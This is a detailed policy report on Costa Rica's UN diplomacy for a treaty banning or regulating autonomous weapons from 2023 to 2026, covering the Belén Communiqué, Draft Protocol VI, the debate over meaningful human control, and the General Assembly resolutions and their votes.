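# Costa Rica's diplomacy on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

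## Autonomous weapons, the two UN forums and Costa Rica's 2023 conference

Costa Rica has had no army since 1948. Since 2023 its government has campaigned for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the use of the rest. It has pursued the treaty in two UN forums. In Geneva, states discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and any one of them can block a decision. In New York, the UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. The campaign took shape at a conference that Costa Rica hosted in February 2023, where Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations.

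### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone circling over a road is remote-controlled if its operator watches the video feed and picks out a truck to hit. It is autonomous if its own software matches sensor data to a stored profile of a military truck and then launches the attack. In that case, the operator chooses the area and the profile but not the truck, and may not know when the attack will come. Orr (2023), in *Regulating autonomous weapons*, warned on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that a software update could be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Confirmed uses were rare when Costa Rica held its conference. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous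 weapons legislation* mentioned a single case recorded by the UN, in which Turkish drones with "a fairly significant autonomy capacity" were used in Libya in 2020. That description does not make clear whether the drones picked their own targets.

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and they contest it because it would determine which weapons a treaty covers. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) collects their views. Several governments want to exclude missile and aircraft defences because armies have used such systems for decades without legal controversy. China insists on the word "lethal" because it fears that the talks will otherwise extend to every weapon with some autonomy. Costa Rica omits the word, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, not on its design. China also wants to agree on a definition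 before negotiating anything else, while several other governments think that negotiators can settle one as they draft specific bans.

### How the two forums decide

The CCW is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers. Its members can add protocols, and last did so in 2003 with one on explosive remnants of war. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention.

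Argentina, which supports new rules, told the UN in 2024 that the CCW, which works by consensus, is the appropriate forum because it includes the states with the most advanced technology in the field. A protocol accepted by the United States, Russia, China and India would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons. But such agreement has been difficult to reach. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who want a treaty, argued in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that a handful of military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked moves towards negotiation since 2021. Varella (2023), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1* for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, also criticised Russia for calling on others to build bridges while using consensus "as a tool to impose its will".

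In the General Assembly, by contrast, the disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, votes on draft resolutions, and the full Assembly then votes on those that pass. Each state has one vote, and none has a veto. All 193 UN members take part, whereas the CCW had 128 parties in 2026; many of the states outside it are Caribbean. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can use them to request a report, convene meetings or open a treaty negotiation. Any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

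The nuclear ban treaty is an example of that trade-off. The General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. The nuclear-armed states did not take part. Voting allowed the treaty to be adopted despite their opposition, but could not make them join it.

### Why Costa Rica took up the subject

Costa Rica had experience with that route, because its ambassador in Geneva, Elayne Whyte Gómez, had chaired the nuclear negotiation. *La promoción del desarme por Costa Rica* (Zamora Zumbado, 2025), a master's thesis by a member of the country's foreign service, describes earlier disarmament work. Costa Rica helped to launch and draft the Arms Trade Treaty, and it held the presidency of the Convention on Cluster Munitions from September 2014 to September 2015. During that year, 11 more states ratified the convention, bringing the total to 95.

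Zamora Zumbado explains this record as "niche diplomacy", in which a small state with no military weight specialises in a subject on which other governments find it credible. Costa Rica also has an interest in strengthening international law because, without an army, it relies on other countries obeying that law. The thesis also identifies weaknesses, including tight budgets, frequent rotation of diplomats and a risk that the work depends on a few individuals.

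In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Costa Rica also raised concerns about criminal groups using autonomous weapons to guard drug shipments, control territory and attack the police. This sets its case somewhat apart from the usual one, which is about battlefields. The concern matters in a region where organised crime is a more familiar threat than war between states.

Costa Rica held this position before the 2023 conference. According to Zamora Zumbado, it had taken part in the Geneva discussions since 2016, argued there for a binding treaty and human control over lethal force, and in 2019 won language in the GGE's mandate pointing towards a framework of rules. At home, three ministries launched a campaign in 2021 "for a country free of autonomous weapons", which they ran with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation. In July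 2022, Costa Rica was one of 13 delegations that submitted Draft Protocol VI, a proposed treaty text, to the GGE.

### The conference of February 2023

The government and FUNPADEM organised the conference, where Latin American and Caribbean states discussed what autonomous weapons would do to people and societies. It met on 23 and 24 February 2023 in Belén, a town in Heredia province near San José, and was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. According to the announcement in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, the aim was to revive the international debate, both within the CCW and in other forums. Shortly before the conference, 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica as part of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, the vice minister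 for multilateral affairs, told them, "We cannot wait any longer," according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*.

Nearly every government in the region sent representatives. Thirteen states from outside it came as observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Nigeria and the Philippines had co-written Draft Protocol VI with Costa Rica, while Russia and the United States were among the states most opposed to negotiating a treaty. Observers had no part in adopting the outcome, so the region's governments had two days to write a text that no major military power could veto.

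The invited speakers pressed for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted by video that nine years of efforts had produced no regulatory framework. Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, focused on systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, wanted bans on autonomous weapons aimed at people and on those with unpredictable effects, with strict limits on the rest. She also reminded delegates that when CCW members had considered weaker standards for cluster munitions than the existing ban, states from the region helped to stop them. The reminder was pointed because it meant Latin American governments had already once preferred a strong treaty made outside the CCW to a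 weak one made inside it.

### What the Belén Communiqué commits states to

The conference ended with the Belén Communiqué. In its opening paragraphs, the delegates describe an "urgent need" for new prohibitions and regulations. They call it paramount to keep meaningful human control, meaning enough human judgement and intervention in the use of force that a person remains answerable for it. The states then commit to working together to promote "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" containing both prohibitions and regulations. They also commit to actively advancing common positions for that negotiation, to keep cooperating with international organisations, civil society and academics, and to keep discussing among themselves recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

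These are rather weak political promises. The delegates only "acknowledge the need for further actions", one of which is to commit to taking part. The text doesn't define autonomous weapons or list the ones to ban. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for weapons treaties, had good reason to present the result favourably. Its *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) welcomed the communiqué as a clear common goal but noted that it set no specific roadmap. Zamora Zumbado calls the communiqué a roadmap for regional action, but Article 36's description is more accurate, because the delegates didn't set a date, a next meeting or a sequence of steps.

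It is unclear how many states endorsed the communiqué. The full text, which Costa Rica attached to its 2024 submission to the United Nations, does not list them and refers only to "the delegates of the Latin American and Caribbean States". The ICRC alone has given three figures. *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (March 2023) gives "more than thirty", *Autonomous weapons* (May 2023) gives 32, and a later statement by the ICRC's president, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, gives 33.

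The figure of 33 matches the number of states in the whole region. All 33 belong to OPANAL, the body that oversees the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, as OPANAL's *Comunicado de los Estados Miembros* (2023) shows. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) credits 33 states with the call but names only 29 regional states as participants, leaving out Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Those four may have endorsed the text without attending, the list may be incomplete, or people may have used 33 as shorthand for "the region". "More than 30" is the safer figure, though it also rests on contemporary reports rather than signatures.

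### Why the communiqué named no forum

The delegates also left open where the negotiation should take place, which is probably why so many of them could agree. Argentina favoured the CCW. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were open to working elsewhere, including in the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council. Caribbean states outside the CCW would have had little reason to commit to negotiating in a body where they had no say over decisions. A text that named either Geneva or New York would have lost the support of some states.

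The same gap let Costa Rica keep promoting Draft Protocol VI in Geneva and still take the communiqué's language to New York, where later in 2023 it belonged to the core group behind a General Assembly resolution. The delegates had only declined to rule out other forums, but some supporters read more into the text. Amnesty International, in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots*, welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums", which the delegates had not made. Article 36 was more accurate in judging that the communiqué made political work outside the CCW normal.

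The United States was unpersuaded, and in early March 2023 the State Department (2023) again told the news site Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate. It said a negotiation would probably fail because states still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. The department proposed that the GGE first work out what international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires of these weapons, and said states wanting a treaty should support that work as an intermediate step. On 16 February, a week before the conference, the United States had also announced a non-binding declaration of good practices for military AI.

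The American point about definitions was fair, and the replies the UN collected a year later support it. But it sets a condition that a consensus forum may never meet, because a government that does not want a treaty can keep disagreeing.

### The wording travels

On 25 March 2023, a month after Belén, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries met in Santo Domingo and adopted the Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). It follows the Belén Communiqué almost paragraph by paragraph and cites it as the model. The group's 22 members include Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so European governments now supported the call too. Nicaragua, which was not on the Belén attendance list, was also among the 22 states that later submitted the text to the UN.

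The leaders added references to human rights law and to non-state armed groups. They also dropped the word "urgent" from the Belén delegates' call for "urgent negotiation", leaving only "negociación" in the Spanish original, though "urgent" reappears in the UN's English version. The difference is small, but urgency was the point on which Costa Rica and Washington disagreed.

Other regional bodies took up the subject in 2023. Orr listed a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. In September the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) held its own conference in Trinidad and Tobago. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the declaration adopted there stressed the danger of autonomous weapons reaching criminals and terrorist groups. Costa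 Rica had raised the subject in the region, but CARICOM's security agency organized this conference with the Trinidadian government and campaigners. By May 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) also listed a declaration from ECOWAS, West Africa's regional bloc.

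## The treaty Costa Rica asks for

Costa Rica's fullest account of the treaty it wants is Draft Protocol VI, a three-page joint text that would add a sixth protocol to the CCW. In March 2022 Costa Rica co-sponsored Argentina and nine other states' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which called for a mandate to negotiate. The group then submitted its own text, Argentina and ten other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), to the July session of the GGE. Nobody has published who drafted which clause, so the text shows only what Costa Rica was willing to sign. Its separate 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General is the better guide to what it would have written alone.

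### Two definitions that fit awkwardly

Article 2 defines autonomous weapon systems as those with autonomy in the functions of "selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". The definition omits the word "lethal", so it would include a weapon that only wounds people or wrecks vehicles.

The article sets a "threshold" of human judgement and intervention for meaningful human control. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, interact with it where necessary, and deactivate it or abort the attack.

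Together, these definitions seem to leave nothing to regulate, because an autonomous weapon applies force without human intervention and control requires human intervention, so every autonomous weapon would lack control. The sensible reading is that the operator doesn't choose the target but can watch and stop the attack, though the draft doesn't state this. Germany raised a similar difficulty in the GGE in March 2025, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025). Germany wanted the working definition to refer to the absence of "further" intervention after activation, because otherwise it would cover only fully autonomous weapons and there would be no point in splitting them into banned and regulated types.

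### The ban and the duties

Under Article 3, states may not develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use an autonomous weapon that meets two conditions: its makers designed its autonomous functions for attacks "outside meaningful human control", and its use does not comply with the principles of international humanitarian law or "the dictates of public conscience". The draft's examples of non-compliance include weapons that cannot tell civilians from combatants, or combatants from soldiers who are out of the fight.

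The rest of the article requires states to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life cycle, including through remote or controlled deactivation. They must register and track autonomous weapons so that commanders and manufacturers can be held to account. They must ensure that weapons do not rely on data that can "perpetuate or amplify social biases" and do not cause lasting environmental damage. These last two duties cover "weapon systems" in general, which would include ordinary artillery, so a state with a large arsenal would be unlikely to accept them as written.

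The 2022 draft has no separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The omission is surprising because Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that an informal group of ten states, including Costa Rica, had asked for such a ban the year before the draft. The ICRC's president also asked for one at the Belén conference. Under the draft, a weapon that targets soldiers could be legal if its operators kept control of it and it could reliably recognise soldiers.

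### A munition that nobody can recall

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander releases one that is programmed to search several hundred square kilometres and attack anything that emits the radar signal of a certain air-defence vehicle. It has no data link, so nobody can watch it or call it back.

This is an autonomous weapon under Article 2, and it meets the first condition of the ban, since its operator can neither supervise it nor abort the attack. (Had the manufacturer fitted a link that the enemy then jammed, the condition might not hold, because nobody *designed* the weapon to work outside human control. The people underneath would face the same danger.)

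Whether the munition meets the second condition depends on where it flies. In a town, the radar vehicle may be parked beside a block of flats, and when the munition dives, nobody can judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Such an attack is hard to reconcile with humanitarian law, though the same attack in an empty desert could well be lawful.

Article 3 joins the conditions with "and", so read literally, it does not ban the desert munition. A reader could still bring the munition under the ban by arguing that public conscience rejects any attack outside human control, but there is no agreed test for what public conscience rejects. A reader could also treat the conditions as two separate kinds of banned weapon. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute,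 discusses them separately in this way.

Under Costa Rica's own legal view, the "and" would make no difference. In its reply in the 2024 United Nations report, Costa Rica argued that weapons which leave no room for human judgement over the use of force "cannot comply with the principles of international law". Any weapon that meets the first condition would then also meet the second. But states opposed to a treaty reject this view, so they could keep the desert munition.

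The duty to maintain control would still apply to them. A state that joined the protocol would have to take measures to ensure that it could deactivate the munition, probably by fitting a data link. This is weaker protection than a ban, since the duty does not expressly stop the state from owning or selling the weapon.

### Reviews, risks and compliance

Article 4 requires states to review weapons under development for compliance with international law, and to review existing ones when a modification changes their use or effects, including modifications that come from a system's own learning. A munition that refined its target profile after each mission could therefore need a new review even if no engineer had altered it. States must also be transparent about "all aspects" of development, although the article allows for national security and commercial secrecy when they bring in outside disciplines.

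Article 5 covers risk assessments, protection against hacking and false data, and measures to keep the weapons away from terrorists and other armed groups. Costa Rica's 2024 reply warned that cybercriminals could hack autonomous weapons and change their targets. This concern is separate from the risk of traffickers buying such weapons.

Enforcement would be light. States would have to pass laws and take other steps to suppress violations by people or on territory under their control. They would meet and report on their own compliance every year, and settle disagreements by consultation. There would be no inspections or court, so the treaty would rely on governments to disclose any banned weapons they had built in secret.

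### What changed in 2023

The group submitted a revised text to the GGE's session of May 2023. According to the group's joint reply in the United Nations report, the revision has a preamble and eight articles instead of seven, because the group moved the regulations into a separate article. The revision also describes human control more concretely, requiring that people be able to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack. States would have to test the weapons rigorously and limit the complexity of their data processing so that people can understand what the weapons do. A new mechanism would allow regular reviews and amendments as technology changes.

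Some of the new regulations use elements of draft articles that the other side, the United States and its allies, had presented in March. This suggests that the two sides were closer on the content of rules than on their legal form.

The revision appears intended to ban weapons that meet either condition, not only those that meet both. The joint reply describes a ban on weapons that "cannot be used with meaningful human control", without a second condition. Elsewhere it refers to weapons that lack such control "or" do not comply with international law. On this reading, the desert munition is banned. But the reply is a summary, not treaty language, and it is carelessly worded. It extends the ban to systems "that cannot be operated in a manner that cannot be predicted", which must be the opposite of what was meant. Negotiators would need to settle the point in the article itself.

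The 2022 document lists 11 sponsors. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 14 for the revision, the original 11 plus Colombia, Palestine and Peru. The group itself counts 13 delegations behind both texts and says that Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later, for a total of 16. The figures agree if Palestine and Peru supported the first draft without appearing on the printed version, and if Colombia added its name to the second after the others. All but Argentina and Uruguay signed the joint reply of May 2024, which still refers to a group of 16.

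### Costa Rica's own reply

Costa Rica also sent the Secretary-General its own reply, which is simpler than the protocol and in places stricter. It calls for the "complete prohibition" of autonomous weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful human control, including those with functions that people cannot predict, explain, anticipate, understand or track. The ban would apply even to weapons used in compliance with humanitarian law, so a state could not defend the desert munition by arguing that the desert is empty.

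For weapons outside the ban, Costa Rica wants rules on target selection and on the time and space in which a weapon operates. Human control would include being able to adjust targets as the surroundings change, switch the weapon off and restrict its autonomy.

Costa Rica worries that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful attacks. If an autonomous weapon hit an ambulance, the commander could blame the software and the manufacturer could blame how the commander used the weapon. Costa Rica therefore wants every decision by such a system to be traceable to a person. The joint reply specifies that a human user must be legally and morally responsible for the effects of an attack.

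Costa Rica gives bias more attention than most governments in this debate do. A system trained on footage in which most fighters wore a certain style of dress might treat other men in that dress as fighters too. Costa Rica wants to require systems that people can examine and explain, so that they do not reproduce discrimination against vulnerable groups. In 2024 it also co-submitted a GGE paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, with Canada, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Canada also sponsored the American-led draft articles at the time, so Costa Rica was working on bias with a government outside its usual group of partners.

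The two replies differ on where to negotiate. The joint reply contains an appeal to the members of the CCW. In its own reply, Costa Rica asks for a negotiating mandate "within the framework of the United Nations", which would allow talks in New York as well as Geneva. Reaching Critical Will reported that Costa Rica had already told CCW members in November 2023, on behalf of a group of Latin American, Caribbean and European states, that a CCW protocol was one way to get a treaty.

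### Did the position move after 2024?

Costa Rica's later statements word its request differently. In April 2025, Costa Rica still called for binding instruments to ensure "meaningful human control" (Ávila, 2025, *Disarmament Comission*). On 23 October, it asked for binding instruments that prohibit "fully autonomous weapons systems" (Chan-Valverde, 2025, *First Committee, Conventional Weapons*).

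Read strictly, that request is narrower. Germany's definition, for example, covers weapons that are completely removed from human control and operate outside a responsible chain of command. A ban based on that definition might not cover the loitering munition, because an officer programmed and launched it.

But Costa Rica probably did not mean to narrow its position. The phrase comes from a short speech that also dealt with explosive weapons, ammunition and the role of women in disarmament. In the same sentence, Ambassador Maritza Chan-Valverde said that decisions on lethal force "must never be delegated to algorithms", which is broader. The wording was also not new, since Costa Rica's group had asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2021. And Costa Rica has used looser shorthand before. Its 2024 reply begins by supporting a treaty "to prohibit autonomous weapons systems", which sounds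 like a ban on all of them, but then explains that Costa Rica does not want to ban them all.

On 9 April 2026 Pizarro Campos (2026), in *Disarmament Commission*, said that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control". "Effective" means much the same as "meaningful". "Verifiable" could matter more, because it implies that someone other than the weapon's owner can check. Draft Protocol VI relies on states reporting on themselves, so verification would go well beyond it. However, Pizarro Campos did not suggest a method, and one adjective in a speech is weak evidence of a new policy. The speech called for agreed principles rather than a treaty, but it was addressed to a body that deliberates and makes recommendations. Costa Rica's position has so far stayed the same despite the new wording.

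In the 2026 speech, Pizarro Campos said that humanitarian law already requires human control, and also that AI in weapons raises questions that are not yet settled in international law. The first claim creates a difficulty for Costa Rica, because opponents can ask why a treaty is needed if the law already requires human control.

### Whether new law is needed

Anand and Puscas compared the proposals made up to 2022 and found that in all of them, governments accepted that humanitarian law applies in full and that weapons that cannot comply with it are unlawful. Governments in Geneva disagree over whether to write these points into a treaty.

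Opponents of a treaty argue that existing rules already bind whoever plans an attack, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends the loitering munition over a crowded town, with no way to limit the harm to civilians, already breaks the law. On this view, the remedy is to apply the law properly. In its 2022 working paper, Russia proposed legal training for troops, legal review of combat documents and advisers for commanders. A ban could also do harm by taking away a weapon that would be lawful over the desert.

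Costa Rica replies that current law leaves some questions unanswered. Chile, which later joined Costa Rica's group, gave the reason in a paper with Mexico that Anand and Puscas summarise: the rules on distinction and proportionality date from a time when a person made the value judgement at the moment of using force. If a weapon uses force hours after launch, the rules do not specify how much the commander must have known beforehand. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly found it well established that humanitarian law limits reliance on autonomous weapons, but "where the limits lie remains debated". The ICRC (2025) holds that existing law prohibits some of these weapons altogether, and wants states to spell out which ones so that developers and users know what they must do.

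This also resolves most of the difficulty in the 2026 speech, because a law can require human control without specifying how much, and a treaty would specify the amount.

Sri Lanka (2023), which is not a sponsor of the draft, argued that states would not have needed the CCW protocol on blinding lasers if general principles were enough. The comparison has limits, because blinding lasers are one narrow type of weapon, while engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. But the protocol does show that CCW members have made specific rules before, under the same general law. Doubts about existing law also extend beyond small states without advanced weapons. In the United Nations report, China described "considerable uncertainty" over whether existing law is adequate and suggested a ban, modelled on the laser protocol, on "unacceptable" systems.

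A second objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be law. At least one government told the Secretary-General that the concept was not useful and that no single standard could fit every weapon. Israel made a more precise argument in a transcribed session of the GGE. It said that once the people planning an attack have chosen a specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, so a text should not require another at the moment of engagement.

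That argument is convincing for a homing missile fired at a particular ship, but not for the loitering munition, because the commander chose a type of target and an area, not a specific vehicle. Costa Rica's group answered the charge of vagueness in its revision by listing what people must be able to limit. The ICRC has suggested another solution, which is to let human control guide how a treaty is drafted and interpreted even if the text does not require it. Negotiators could then debate limits on how long a weapon operates and over how large an area, instead of the word "meaningful".

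Israel also wants a narrow definition. In March 2025 it argued, as India and the United States had, that the GGE should deal only with *lethal* systems. It warned that including others could draw the group into policing and other matters outside the CCW's remit. It also feared that a loose definition would cover homing missiles that armies have used for decades. Costa Rica wanted the word "lethal" deleted. According to the United Nations transcript, its co-sponsors Sierra Leone and Peru were prepared to keep it if the text made clear that it covers injury and damage to objects as well as death. This would remove most of the restriction Israel wanted.

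Some governments prefer voluntary guidelines. In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed principles and good practices that each state would apply through its own system. The United Kingdom separately proposed a manual on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. States could begin using such documents without waiting years for ratifications, and could revise them as the technology changes. Military powers that would never join a treaty might also accept them.

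The American position went beyond voluntary measures. Draft articles from the United States and six allies specify prohibitions, which the sponsors present as requirements of existing law (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2023). But Reaching Critical Will pointed out that the political declaration on military AI that Washington had announced weeks earlier did not recognise that any autonomous weapons should be banned.

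The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes several of Costa Rica's co-sponsors, answered in March 2023 that voluntary principles cannot replace clear legal rules, according to Stop Killer Robots. Article 6 of Draft Protocol VI would require each member to pass laws against violations, so that an officer or a manufacturer could face prosecution at home. By contrast, a government can endorse good practices without changing any law, and can drop them if they hinder it in a war. But the protocol would not bind states that refuse to join, including those whose weapons worry Costa Rica most.

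## Votes in New York and the Vienna conference

The General Assembly's First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Costa Rica was one of the states that submitted the 2023, 2024 and 2025 drafts. Austria led the group and introduced the 2025 draft on behalf of Costa Rica and 20 other states.

The votes below are in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted no | Costa Rica |
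|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A UN report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia; also Niger in committee | First sponsor |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | First sponsor |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completed elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (full Assembly) | First sponsor |
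| Draft L.37 (2026) | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | Unconfirmed | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Unconfirmed |

Support in the committee was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the request had become much stronger. That is a gain for the sponsors, but governments give up little by voting yes because the resolutions are not binding.

### 2023: a report

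A group of states from several regions drafted the first text through consultations in Geneva and New York, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United Nations record lists 27 first sponsors and 16 states that joined later. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the first sponsors, alongside treaty supporters such as Costa Rica, Mexico and the Philippines.

The group could attract such a mixed list because it asked for little. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report governments' views on autonomous weapons and how to deal with them. Governments could reply without committing to a treaty, and states outside the CCW could take part on the same terms as its members. Klare and Liang (2024) wrote in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that the resulting report summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Costa Rica set out its own version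 of the treaty in its reply to the request.

### Vienna, April 2024

While governments were preparing their replies, Austria held a conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads" in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. It was open to all countries, unlike the regional meeting in Belén, which outsiders had attended as observers. In Vienna, 144 states took part.

Austria closed the Vienna conference with a chair's summary that affirmed a commitment to work urgently for an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons. A chair's summary is weaker than a communiqué in one respect, because the host writes it and the participants don't negotiate it line by line. The attendance of 144 governments is therefore not evidence that they all wanted a treaty. There were far fewer delegates at Belén, but they had adopted the communiqué's wording themselves.

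Stop Killer Robots (2025) later called Vienna "a major moment" that had shown strong political will. The coalition campaigns for a treaty, so it had an interest in saying this. Its more modest claim, that Vienna and the regional meetings widened participation beyond the usual arms control circles, is easier to accept. Austria hosted the conference and wrote its summary, so the result was more Austria's work than Costa Rica's.

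### 2024: a meeting in New York

That autumn the sponsors proposed a second resolution that went further than the first. It set up consultations in New York, which Human Rights Watch (2024) described as a new forum under UN auspices. For the first time, the Assembly would hold its own discussion of autonomous weapons instead of only commenting on the one in Geneva.

The number of sponsors fell from 43 to 28. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were no longer on the list that the United Nations published, while Brazil had joined. Their absence suggests that some European governments were more comfortable with a report than with a second forum, but it doesn't amount to opposition, since a government can vote for a draft without sponsoring it.

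The sponsors also settled for less than they had wanted. According to Stop Killer Robots, a small number of "highly-militarised states" demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. None of those states had a veto, so the sponsors could have put their own version to a vote, but they presumably gave way to keep the majority large.

### A Costa Rican in the chair

Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador in New York, chaired the First Committee during the 2024–25 session, when it approved a draft her country had sponsored.

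The Assembly's rules of procedure allowed Costa Rica to sponsor and support the resolution while Chan chaired the committee, but limited the advantage this could bring. The chair opens and closes meetings, gives delegates the floor, rules on points of order and announces decisions, all under the committee's authority. She does not vote, but another member of her delegation can vote for the country. Chan could encourage delegations to agree and keep the work on schedule, but she was expected to treat the draft like any other, and she could not change its wording or stop Russia from calling for a vote.

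The post did bring visibility. When the consultations opened in May 2025, Chan was one of the few opening speakers, along with the UN Secretary-General, the president of the ICRC and Sierra Leone's foreign minister. She represented the committee, and Costa Rica's delegation gave its national statements separately.

Costa Rica held another post in the committee the following year, when Ana Ávila was rapporteur, the official who presents the committee's report to the full Assembly. In her remarks in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, she described how many drafts the committee had adopted, how many had gone to a vote and how much time it had saved, but she did not argue for a treaty.

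### The consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were open and informal, so delegates exchanged views without negotiating a text. After the opening, the chair of the GGE gave a briefing on the talks in Geneva, and a UN official introduced the Secretary-General's report. Later sessions covered law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, each starting with invited experts. Governments, campaigners and academics spoke. Another session covered regional and global conferences.

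Costa Rica was one of the more active delegations. The speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) include it in the sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, ethics and conferences, the last of which was the obvious place to present Belén. The experts in the security session included an official from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The agency's presence matters for Costa Rica, which worries that traffickers could acquire autonomous weapons, a concern that gets little attention in talks about the law of armed conflict.

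The same lists show that the major military powers opposed to a treaty left most of the substantive discussion to its supporters. China, India, Israel and the United States spoke after the briefing on Geneva but in none of the five thematic sessions. Russia spoke after the briefing and in the session on law.

Human Rights Watch (2025) took the attendance of 96 countries as a sign of broad interest. That is about half the UN's membership and a respectable turnout for a first meeting with no decisions on its agenda, but 70 fewer countries attended than had voted to hold the meeting. Many governments evidently support discussing the subject without giving it much of their diplomats' time.

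At the consultations, Stop Killer Robots asked for another meeting under the Assembly and for a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

### 2025: elements, "with a view to future negotiations"

The sponsors did neither. In the draft that the United Nations published in October 2025, the Assembly "encourages States to conduct further exchanges" but does not arrange any. It mainly asks the members of the CCW to work towards completing the set of elements that the GGE is developing, "with a view to future negotiations".

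This was the first of the resolutions to make negotiation the purpose of the work in Geneva, but its wording is cautious. It gives no date for negotiations, and "instrument" does not have to mean a treaty. The phrase "legally binding instrument" appears only in the preamble, where the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's call for one.

In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect what it saw as a clear majority wish to launch negotiations urgently, and regretted the lack of further consultations. It also acknowledged that the sponsors had held back because they wanted to support the GGE's existing mandate without prejudging its result. The mandate still had a year to run, and a call for talks in New York would have given opponents an excuse to abandon it.

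The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, but in 2025 it voted no for the first time, despite the modest wording. Its reasons probably went beyond autonomous weapons, because in the same session it also opposed a general resolution on military AI and, joined only by Israel, one on preventing an arms race in outer space. India, which had voted no in 2023, neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained.

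States disagreed more than the vote on the whole text shows. Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, and Iran, Russia and the United States did so on this draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results. In the full Assembly, the paragraph about future negotiations passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, while the whole resolution passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The paragraph received fewer yes votes mostly because some states did not take part in that vote, but the number of abstentions also doubled. Four states voted against putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

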